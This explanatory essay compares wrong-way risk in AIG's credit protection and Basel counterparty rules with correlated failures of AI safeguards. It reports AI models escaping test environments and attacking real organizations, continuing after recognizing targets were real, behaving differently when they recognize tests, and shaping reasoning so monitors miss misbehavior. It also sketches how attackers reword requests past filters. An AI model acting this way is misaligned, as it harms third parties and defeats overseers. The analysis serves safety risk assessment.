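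AIG still needed cash after the rescue. By 1 October 2008, it had drawn about $62 billion of the Federal Reserve's $85 billion credit line, much of it to repay securities borrowers. The Panel says that about $24 billion remained by November, and that it was doubtful this would cover the collateral calls that another downgrade would bring.

Banks now distinguish between two kinds of collateral. Variation margin, which AIG's buyers were demanding, covers the loss in value so far. Initial margin is an extra amount, usually posted at the start, to cover price moves between the seller's last payment and the day the buyer replaces the contract. Rules phased in from 2016 require large financial firms to exchange both on most swaps that do not go through a clearing house.

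Initial margin might have kept AIG's position from growing so large by making the swaps less profitable. At 5 percent, AIG would have had to post $3.9 billion on its $78 billion of CDO swaps before any price fell. The margin on a single $1 billion tranche would have been $50 million. If borrowing that money cost AIG one percentage point more than the margin earned, it would have spent $500,000 a year, or half the income from a fee of 0.1 percent. A sudden price fall would still have led to large calls for variation margin, which AIG would have had to meet from the same cash.

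### Limits on any one seller

Since 2019, the Basel standard on large exposures has generally capped a bank's exposure to a single counterparty at 25 percent of its core capital, to keep the bank from depending too heavily on one firm. If a bank buys protection on a loan and counts the loan as safer for that reason, it must add the protected amount to its exposure to the seller.

Wrong-way risk makes limits on swaps hard to enforce, because the exposure grows without any new trade. Suppose a bank sets a limit of $500 million on a seller and buys protection from it on $2 billion of tranches. The protection has almost no market value at first, so the bank is far below its limit. If the tranches fall to 60 cents on the dollar, the exposure rises to $800 million. The bank can no longer reduce it cheaply, because any other seller will charge a great deal to take over the protection and the original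 seller may be short of cash.

A limit on the exposure under stress would have stopped the bank at the start. If the bank assumes that the tranches fall to 60 cents on the dollar, it reaches the $500 million limit after buying protection on $1.25 billion of them. The Basel Committee recommends such limits alongside limits on current exposure and on the gross amount of the contracts. It also wants banks to review a breach caused by market movements as seriously as one caused by a new trade.

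Even a well-designed limit on exposure to each seller leaves a buyer exposed to several sellers failing together. A bank that reaches its limit with one bond insurer can buy protection from another that has the same mortgage exposure. Merrill Lynch bought from several insurers, but between January and June 2008 S&P took away the triple-A ratings of five bond insurers, including MBIA and Ambac.

### Central clearing

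After two firms agree on a swap, a central counterparty, or clearing house, becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller. Clearing of credit default swaps began only after AIG's rescue. In 2009 the G20 governments agreed to move standardised derivatives to clearing houses, and American and European rules now require this for the main credit default swap indices.

Clearing lets offsetting debts cancel. Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million, B owes bank C $100 million, and C owes A $100 million. If A fails, B may lose $100 million. In a clearing house, each bank's debt and claim cancel, so nobody loses anything.

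Clearing house members post initial margin, pay variation margin at least daily, and contribute to a shared default fund. If a member fails, the clearing house first uses that member's margin and default fund contribution, then some of its own capital, and then the other members' contributions. A buyer therefore no longer depends mainly on the firm that sold it the swap.

Critics object that central clearing concentrates risk in the clearing house. If it fails, all of its members lose their protection on the same day. Its members are mostly the same large banks, so a crisis that ruins one of them will weaken the others just when the clearing house needs their money. Clearing houses also raise their margin requirements when markets become volatile, which drains cash from members when they may already be short of it.

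Partial clearing can increase exposure. Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million on credit default swaps, and B owes A $80 million on interest rate swaps. If they settle everything together, only $20 million is at risk. If they clear only the credit default swaps, the clearing house has a $100 million claim on A, and A has a separate $80 million claim on B. Before any margin, exposure rises from $20 million to $180 million.

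Defenders reply that a clearing house concentrates risk very differently from AIG. It has no bet of its own on mortgages, because it has bought every swap it has sold. It loses money only if a member defaults with too little margin to cover the loss. It also sees each member's whole cleared position, whereas AIG's customers could see only their own contracts.

The record mostly supports the defenders of central clearing. When Lehman failed, the London clearing house LCH closed out the bank's $9 trillion of interest rate swaps without using other members' contributions. Those swaps traded in a deep market, though. In 2018 one trader in Nordic electricity contracts defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house, and other members' contributions had to cover more than €100 million of the loss.

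The electricity case is closer to that of AIG's CDO swaps, which were too specialised for clearing to help. A clearing house needs daily prices to calculate margin, and AIG and Goldman had argued for months over what the underlying CDOs were worth. Clearing would mainly have protected buyers of standard contracts.

A bank that clears trades for its clients keeps some of the risk, since it has to pay the clearing house if a client fails. The Basel Committee therefore tells banks to work out for themselves whether the clearing house's margin requirement is enough for certain types of client, rather than simply passing it on.

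### Capital rules aimed at wrong-way risk

Basel III, the set of bank capital rules published in 2010, added a capital charge for losses on the credit valuation adjustment (CVA). Earlier rules had made banks hold capital in case a counterparty defaulted, but not in case its promise lost value before any default. Banks' $54 billion of deductions on bond insurers were largely for such losses in value.

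The original version of the charge still left out much of the wrong-way risk. Its formula used the expected exposure over all outcomes, as the independent CVA does, and allowed the counterparty's credit spread to change but not the exposure. Suppose a bank has a $1 billion claim on an insurer and a CVA of 5 percent, or $50 million. If the percentage doubles to 10 percent, the bank loses another $50 million. If the claim also doubles, because the CDOs behind it have fallen, the CVA rises to $200 million and the bank loses $150 million. Adding the separate effects of the two changes would give only $100 million.

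The Committee revised the charge in 2017 and again in 2020. The charge now covers changes in exposure, and banks using the more advanced method must allow for any significant dependence between exposure and the counterparty's credit quality. They still have to estimate that dependence from very little data. Banks can reduce the charge by buying credit default swaps on the counterparty, as Goldman bought them on AIG, but they then depend on another seller.

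Basel III is much stricter if the counterparty has a legal connection to the company whose debt the swap covers. Suppose a bank buys protection on a company's $100 million bond from that company's subsidiary. The bond has a 2 percent chance of default and would then be worth 40 cents on the dollar, so the average exposure is $1.2 million. The bank instead has to assume that the company has failed, which makes the exposure $60 million, and that it will recover nothing from the subsidiary.

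A test for a legal connection between the seller and the underlying asset works well for a put option that a company sells on its own shares. It would have missed AIG and the bond insurers, which had no legal connection to the mortgages. The Basel Committee's wider guidance on economic dependence would have caught them.

To account for the more general kind of wrong-way risk, the rules normally require banks that model their own exposures to multiply the result by 1.4. Supervisors can require a higher multiplier, and may let a bank use its own estimate if it is at least 1.2. The multiplier also accounts for other weaknesses in the models.

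A multiplier of 1.4 may be reasonable for a large, mixed portfolio of interest rate and currency swaps, but it is far too small for mortgage protection bought from a seller that itself depends on mortgages. In the earlier bond example, it raises the expected exposure from $2 million to $2.8 million, while the exposure if the seller fails is $50 million.

Stress testing does not require a single number. A bank chooses a bad but possible event and calculates what each counterparty would owe and whether it could pay. In 2007, UBS might have assumed that a $1 billion tranche fell to 60 cents on the dollar while its insurer went bankrupt, and calculated a loss of $400 million. UBS's reports showed no risk on such a position. A bank can also run the test in reverse, starting from the seller's failure and asking what would cause it. For a bond insurer, the cause would have been a fall in the value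 of the securities it had guaranteed.

A stress test doesn't require an estimate of correlation, but someone has to think of the scenario and take it seriously. A manager who believes that super-senior tranches cannot lose money will not test for a 40 percent loss on them.

### Archegos and the 2024 guidelines

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 showed that large banks could still miss wrong-way risk long after the first Basel III reforms. The firm, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, had used swaps with several banks to bet heavily on a few companies' shares. When the shares fell, Archegos owed the banks money just as its own wealth disappeared. The banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse.

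Suppose a fund has $10 billion of its own money and uses all of it as initial margin for $50 billion of swaps on the same shares, divided equally among five banks. Each bank has $10 billion of swaps and $2 billion of margin. If the shares fall by 15 percent, the fund owes each bank $1.5 billion of variation margin. It has no cash left, so it defaults. Each bank's margin still covers its loss. But all five banks then sell the shares they had bought to hedge the swaps, and the price falls to 35 percent below where it began. The loss on each bank's swaps is now $3.5 billion, which exceeds its margin by $1.5 billion.

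A bank that looked only at its own $10 billion of swaps would have expected a much smaller fall when it sold. It might not have known that four other banks had the same position.

Banks get almost no warning of this from the usual exposure model. They simulate thousands of possible market movements to estimate potential future exposure, a high but plausible exposure at a future date. For a client that posts collateral daily, the model assumes that variation margin has covered all losses up to the default. Initial margin then covers nearly every price movement expected while the bank closes out the trades. As the Basel Committee explains, the estimate is therefore at or near zero almost by construction.

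Variation margin did not cover the losses at Archegos. When the firm defaulted, one dealer was short more than $1 billion in variation margin, although its model had projected no shortfall.

The Basel Committee responded in December 2024 with its *Final guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024), which replace advice from January 1999 on dealing with heavily indebted institutions. The Committee asks banks to investigate clients thoroughly and keep doing so, plan how to reduce exposures, measure them in several ways, and strengthen oversight.

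Under the Committee's consolidated guidelines of January 2026, banks should have a dedicated framework for identifying, measuring and limiting wrong-way risk that goes beyond compliance with the rules. They should compare their models with what happened at Archegos and at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. Stress tests should apply market shocks to the trades and the collateral at the same time, and should include cases in which the bank cannot collect or sell the collateral.

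The Committee also recommends simple measures that need no model, such as the gross amount of a client's contracts. Gross amounts would have revealed the positions that UBS's net reports hid. Banks also should not treat the support a client expects from another company as equal to a written guarantee. The same caution would apply to a buyer who assumed in 2008 that the government would save AIG.

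These guidelines have less force than the Committee's standards, which member countries have agreed to adopt in full. The Committee formally assesses whether countries have adopted its standards. It does not do this for guidelines, although it has said it will monitor how countries implement these. Their effect will depend heavily on supervisors in each country.

Protection against a seller's failure will also depend on whether banks are willing to lose business. The Committee warns that competition can push banks to keep lowering their margin requirements, and says they should preferably not relax their terms to please a client. AIG's triple-A rating once gave it the bargaining power to decide whether to post collateral at all. Today, a bank that asks a profitable client for more margin still risks losing it to a bank that asks for less.

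## AI safeguards that may fail together

AI developers face a similar problem, because the safeguards meant to stop a model from causing harm may fail just when it becomes dangerous. These safeguards include safety training, filters on the model's answers, monitors that watch what it does, and isolated test environments. No safeguard is very reliable alone, so companies combine them. OpenAI describes the combined controls on its research systems as "defense in depth", an engineering term for layers of protection that back one another up.

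Layers of safeguards can depend on each other or on the danger itself. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail for the same reason, as with the two protection sellers that relied on the same computer system. A safeguard has wrong-way risk if it becomes more likely to fail as the model or situation becomes more dangerous.

Suppose a test detects a hidden fault in 99 percent of weak models but in only half of strong ones. If a developer tries it on 98 weak models and two strong ones, all with the fault, the test should detect the fault in about 98 percent of them. That average is far above the rate for the strong models, which could do the most harm. UBS had the same problem with its bond insurers' ratings, which averaged good and bad years.

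### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the effect of common causes of failure with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If an accident requires all ten to fail and their failures are independent, its probability is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is one in ten. A single technique that fails 1 percent of the time would then be ten times as safe as all ten combined.

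Even a fairly rare common cause can make it much more likely that all the techniques fail together. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an event that breaks all ten at once, and that otherwise each fails independently about 9.1 percent of the time. Each technique still fails a tenth of the time overall, but the chance that all ten fail is now just over 1 percent, which is 100 million times what it would be if their failures were independent. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly reduce that chance.

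Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for alignment, or making a model behave as people intend. Three fit easily into how companies already train language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model judges the answers, following written rules. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.

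The other four techniques are further from current practice or work differently. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier pieces for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined results to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

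The next table gives Dung and Mai's ratings. "Yes" means that the technique may fail under that condition.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept a costly technique | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
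| The model learns early to feign good behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Training on one bad habit spreads bad behavior widely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

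RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer that uses RLHF and adds the other two is still exposed to all five. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have far fewer weaknesses, but both would be expensive, and Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained by iterated amplification.

They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that is only pretending to behave well, which representation engineering could miss, and representation engineering has few of debate's weaknesses. According to the table, only one problem threatens both: good behavior in training may not carry over to new situations. But nobody knows whether debate works in practice, or whether developers can combine it cheaply with ordinary training. If it proves too expensive, developers won't use the pair at all, so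 representation engineering can't make up for that failure.

The table and the text disagree in places. The table rates iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the text says that systems working on different pieces of a task might deceive people or collude. The text also counts extreme capabilities as a weakness of Scientist AI, while the table is unclear on this. A later passage suggests that representation engineering has no problem with new situations, which contradicts both the table and the earlier analysis. If that passage were right, the pair would have no shared weakness.

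These ratings come from theoretical argument, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. The ratings leave out how likely each condition is and how often techniques would fail together if it arose. For example, if two techniques each fail half the time when a model feigns good behavior, both would fail half the time if they fail in the same cases, but a quarter of the time if they fail independently. The table would look the same either way. Dung and Mai also leave out safety tests, monitoring and other controls that companies use on a finished model. They think these could be valuable layers because they work so differently from training.

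Independence between safeguards is less useful against an intelligent adversary, whether that is the model itself or a person attacking the system. Suppose a safe has three locks with 100 settings each. A thief who learns nothing until all three are right may have to try a million combinations. If each lock clicks when its setting is right, the thief needs at most 300 tries. The locks are equally independent in both cases, but the clicks let the thief solve them one at a time. In the same way, a capable adversary could work out how to defeat unrelated safeguards one by one, then make them all fail at once.

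Dung and Mai partly allow for this, since a model that feigns good behavior or colludes is already working against its safeguards. But their table does not show whether an adversary could find a separate weakness in each layer. Its evidence of shared weaknesses is therefore a reason for concern, but a lack of shared weaknesses would be a much weaker reason for reassurance.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

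Developers often use one language model to monitor another, which helps less if both make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this common cause of failure more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, describes tests in which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitored Astra.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. To avoid counting agreement on correct answers, they looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong.

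| Set of questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on HELM. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying a monitor from another company may therefore help less than expected, and the benefit may shrink as models improve.

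Kim and colleagues also tested how models grade one another. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to questions with four choices, and its judge would also get 50 of those questions wrong. If both choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 50 questions, the judge accepts 30 wrong answers. If they picked among the wrong choices at random, it would accept about 17. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

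The agreement may have causes other than similar training. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error. Answering exam questions is also quite different from spotting sabotage.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models might already have seen, the average was 0.78. In other research, the correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. An unexpected event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation may come from the questions themselves.

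Such a high correlation leaves little to gain from asking several models. If three forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by two thirds when their errors are independent, by about half when the correlation is 0.2, and by only 15 percent when it is 0.77.

All of this is evidence of common-cause failure. It would also be evidence of wrong-way risk if models shared errors more often on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones, but neither study tested this.

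### One contractor and four developers

Safeguards can also share a supplier. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organizations' computer systems during tests run with the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular confirmed in September that the breaches were all part of the same issue, according to *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* in The Business Times.

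The tests measured how well a model could attack computer networks by having it find a secret on a simulated one. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In one test, Irregular had also given a fictional company a name that matched a real website's address.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to a total of three real organizations. That is about one run in 23,500, but the average is misleading because all six involved Irregular's test environments. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

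Each developer had its own models, staff and safety training, but all four depended on Irregular to keep the models isolated. A developer could not have discovered this shared weakness by comparing its training methods with a competitor's. Banks that hedged separately but all bought their protection from AIG were in a similar position.

The open connection also weakened other safeguards. Anthropic had switched off its usual filters and monitoring against misuse because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That left the isolation and the models' own safety training as safeguards. Once the isolation had failed, the instructions were false, and models that might have refused to attack a real company treated real systems as part of the exercise.

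The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it realized that its target was real. Google's Gemini also stopped in all three of its incidents, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

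Anthropic suggests newer models may respond better, but a few incidents with different targets are not enough to establish that. It also says its normal safeguards would have blocked the attacks. That is plausible, since the attacks were fairly basic, but Anthropic had removed those safeguards for the tests.

The misconfiguration was a common-cause failure with little sign of wrong-way risk. It left the internet connection open to both weak and strong models, although a strong model could do more damage with it. A separate breach in July fits wrong-way risk much better. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A less capable model would probably have stayed inside, so the isolation was more likely to fail against a more dangerous model.

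ComplexDiscovery stresses that the summer's incidents had different causes. It also describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, retrieved test answers through an overly broad list of permitted websites. Irregular no longer lets the models it tests reach the internet, according to an unnamed source cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That should prevent the same mistake, but it would not stop a model that can find a new way out of the test environment.

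### Tests that models recognize

A safety test can carry wrong-way risk if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognize, but never in tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 3 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 9.7 percent of them, and if it recognizes 90 percent, it will misbehave in only 1 percent. The model looks much safer in the second case, but it behaves the same in real use. If more capable models are better at recognizing tests, then tests are least informative for the models that could do the most harm.

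Researchers usually measure test recognition by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and counting how often it includes a statement that the model may be in a test.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about rules against scheming before they acted. OpenAI reports that covert actions, such as withholding information from the user, fell sharply. But *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a summary of the study, reports that both models also more often mentioned being tested.

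| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Mentions of a test before | Mentions of a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

When the researchers also added or removed remarks about tests in the models' reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed, so recognizing a test can affect behavior. But the extra mentions of tests cannot explain the whole improvement. If both rates come from the same runs, these mentions could account for at most about 2 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3's covert actions fell, and for less than 5 of o4-mini's 8.4 points. The rest could reflect better behavior, or test recognition that the models did not state.

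Models can come to mention tests more often without safety training. In an experimental run where OpenAI trained a model only to be more capable, mentions of a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

But more training does not always have this effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research that followed OLMo-3, an open model, through its stages of training. Mentions of tests were negligible after the initial training on text and rose substantially when the model learned from example answers. They fell when it learned which of two answers people preferred, then rose again with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Extending that last stage roughly doubled the mentions. According to the same paper, the evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior.

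OpenAI's September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra show more test recognition but also give some reason for optimism. The company simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, but Astra took 53 percent fewer actions at the second-highest level of severity, such as deleting data without permission. Neither model reached the highest level. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had shown test awareness, the difference was about 57 percent, so the awareness that the models expressed does not explain Astra's better result.

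The simulation was also fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to tell an original run from Astra's simulated one, Sol mistook the simulated run for the original 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Astra recognized testing much more often in Apollo Research's own tests, which were designed to tempt a model into deception. At the same reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At its highest setting, the rate rose to 50.6 percent. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence in either direction, because it had only three days for its tests and Astra recognized too many of them.

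Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its reasoning often included the possibility that the targets were not real. If it attacked only because it correctly judged them to be fake, the tests exaggerate the danger. But the institute notes that models in earlier incidents had wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated, as Mythos 5 did. A test that seems unrealistic can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and wrong-way risk arises only when recognition hides misbehavior.

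Counting how often models mention tests may miss the most worrying cases. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studied a model that researchers had trained to behave differently under oversight. On an outside benchmark, this model mentioned tests in 0 to 1 percent of episodes, compared with 6 to 23 percent for the untrained model and a control version. Because the researchers produced this behavior on purpose, the result shows a flaw in the measure but not how common such models are.

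### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

The chain of thought is also a safeguard, because a monitor can read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra's "monitorability", meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehavior, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI tested three monitors. One saw only the model's reasoning, another saw only its actions and answers, and the third saw everything. Astra was generally harder to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning or saw everything. It was easier to monitor from its actions and answers alone, although OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests. Astra was harder to monitor mainly because its reasoning was shorter and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Much of the gap disappeared when it reasoned at greater length.

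Astra also had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI had models answer difficult questions while following an instruction about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. A model that can shape its reasoning could in principle make it look innocent, although following a harmless instruction is not deception. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to avoid detection.

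Comparing the three models suggests wrong-way risk, because the most capable model's reasoning is the hardest to trust. Comparing tasks gives more mixed evidence. A dangerous plan that needs long reasoning gives the monitor more evidence, so monitoring may work better on complicated plans than on simple ones. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide such reasoning inside unrelated text. But Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor that reads its reasoning could miss more harmful tasks.

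The causes of the decline are uncertain. Astra uses looped transformers, a design that several outside experts worry could lead to models whose reasoning people cannot read at all. Fortune (2026) reported that they were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI had not deliberately rewarded particular kinds of reasoning.

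OpenAI argues that Astra is safer overall because it violates restrictions less often than Sol, and because the worst monitoring results came from tests in which it was instructed to evade detection. Less misbehavior can make up for a weaker monitor. If a model takes half as many severe actions but the monitor misses twice the share of them, the number of undetected severe actions stays the same.

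But OpenAI measured part of that decline with a monitor, which flagged 34 actions by Astra and 73 by Sol as severe in the simulation of staff tasks. If the monitor misses a larger share of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's, the true difference is smaller. If it caught 90 percent of Sol's severe actions, it would have to catch only 42 percent of Astra's for the two models to have taken equally many. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are obvious even without seeing the model's reasoning. The figures are less reassuring about subtler misbehavior, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research, which a monitor that sees only the model's actions can easily misclassify as an honest error.

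## Whether the comparison holds, and what credit a safeguard should earn

The failures of AIG and the bond insurers suggest an argument about AI safeguards:

1. Developers and regulators judge a model to be less risky because it has safeguards.
2. They decide how much less risky from how often the safeguards fail in tests.
3. Some conditions make a model more dangerous and also make its safeguards more likely to fail.
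4. The safeguards therefore get too much credit, and the error is largest in the most dangerous cases.

Credit here means the amount by which safeguards lower a model's assessed risk, much as protection from AIG lowered the capital a bank had to hold. The conclusion follows only if safeguard tests include the troublesome conditions less often than they occur in reality. If a developer tested its safeguards only in dangerous cases, and those conditions came up as often as in reality, the measured failure rates would be accurate.

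### Three safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time

Suppose a model can do harm only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails in 10 percent of cases. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1 percent of cases.

Now suppose some users have discovered a phrase that gets past all three safeguards, and they use it in 2 percent of cases. Each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time overall, so it must fail about 8.2 percent of the time when nobody uses the phrase. All three now fail together in about 2.05 percent of cases, nearly always because of the phrase.

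So far the phrase is only a common cause of failure. It creates wrong-way risk if the people who look for such phrases are mostly those planning serious harm. If 1 percent of requests are dangerous and half of those include the phrase, all three safeguards fail in about 50 percent of dangerous cases.

| Share of dangerous cases with the phrase | Chance that all three safeguards fail in a dangerous case | Harmful results in 1,000 dangerous cases |
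|---|---|---|
| No such phrase exists, and failures are independent | 0.1% | 1 |
| 2%, the same as in all cases | 2.05% | 21 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 500 |

Each safeguard's overall failure rate is 10 percent in every row. The shared weakness makes a joint failure about 20 times as likely. In the last row, the link between this weakness and danger multiplies that likelihood by a further 24.

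Ordinary tests could miss all of this. If the developer's tests never include the phrase, each safeguard fails in 8.2 percent of them. In 1,000 tests, the developer would more likely than not see no joint failure. The developer might then conclude that the safeguards were independent.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help in the last row. One that fails 40 percent of the time but is unaffected by the phrase would cut the chance of harm in a dangerous case from 50 to 20 percent. For this reason, Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses from the existing safeguards to a more reliable one with the same weaknesses.

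### The evidence for each step

Developers count their safeguards, as Anthropic did when it said that its normal safeguards would have blocked its models' break-ins. There is nothing wrong with this in principle, because safeguards that work reduce risk. The argument is only against giving them too much credit. Even in the last row of the table, safeguards stop half of the dangerous requests, so a regulator that gave them no credit would overestimate the harm by a factor of two.

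The credit a safeguard earns also depends heavily on tests that developers design. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as decisions. UBS similarly relied mainly on its own ratings of the bond insurers.

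But developers do more than measure average failure rates. In adversarial testing, people search for ways to defeat a safeguard, so the results come closer to the failure rate in dangerous cases. The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, requires such testing for the most capable models. Developers can also learn from what happens after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, formally asked some developers about outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The argument is therefore weaker against a developer that tests aggressively, though it remains strong for conditions that the testers did not think of or could not reproduce.

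The claim that danger and safeguard failure rise together has the least evidence. The best evidence for it is the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment and the lower monitorability of Astra's reasoning. The misconfiguration behind the break-ins by Anthropic's models does not support the claim, because it affected weak and strong models alike.

Greater capability can also come with less danger, as Astra's lower rate of severe actions suggests. There is reasonable support for wrong-way risk in two safeguards, isolation and the monitoring of written reasoning, but much less for it in filters. Nobody has measured the equivalent of the 50 percent in the example.

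If danger and failure rise together, and tests under-represent the conditions responsible, the tests will understate the risk. A developer could give its most dangerous models extra protection, which helps, but it has to be the right kind. In the example, adding the unaffected fourth safeguard for dangerous requests still leaves a 20 percent chance of harm, which is 200 times the 0.1 percent that the developer would have calculated for the original three.

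### How safeguards differ from sellers of protection

The comparison works better for the error in the calculation than for the reasons sellers failed. AIG could not post the same collateral to two buyers, but a filter that blocks one request is just as able to block the next. A large number of dangerous requests therefore does not by itself make a filter fail, which weakens the argument considerably.

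Human review is an exception. Suppose a monitor flags 200 actions a day and the staff have time to check 250. If an attack produces 5,000 alerts in a day, they can check only 5 percent of them. Their time runs out when it is needed most, much as AIG's cash did.

A developer can also test a safeguard far more thoroughly than a bank could test a seller of protection such as AIG. The developer can run a filter thousands of times and create the conditions it is worried about. If about 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. But that bound applies only to cases like those tested, and a model that recognizes tests may behave differently in real use.

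The market price of swaps on MBIA's debt showed that traders distrusted the company before it was downgraded. A safeguard such as a filter has no market price to reveal a loss of confidence. AIG's buyers could also demand collateral, whereas most people whom an AI model might harm have no contract with its developer. Both differences strengthen the argument, because an overestimate of a safeguard can last longer. One advantage of having no collateral calls is that a false alarm about a safeguard can't start a run on it.

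The presence of adversaries strengthens the argument most. An attacker deliberately looks for requests that a filter misses, whereas the fall in house prices that hurt AIG was not aimed at the company. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests, and an attacker rewords the same request 100 times. If each version has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of success. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10 percent, unless the attacker opens more accounts. The developer can learn little about either figure from a failure rate measured on ordinary requests.

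Developers can repair software quickly, which weakens the argument. An insurer in trouble had to persuade investors to give it capital, while a developer can sometimes update a filter for every user within hours. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change.

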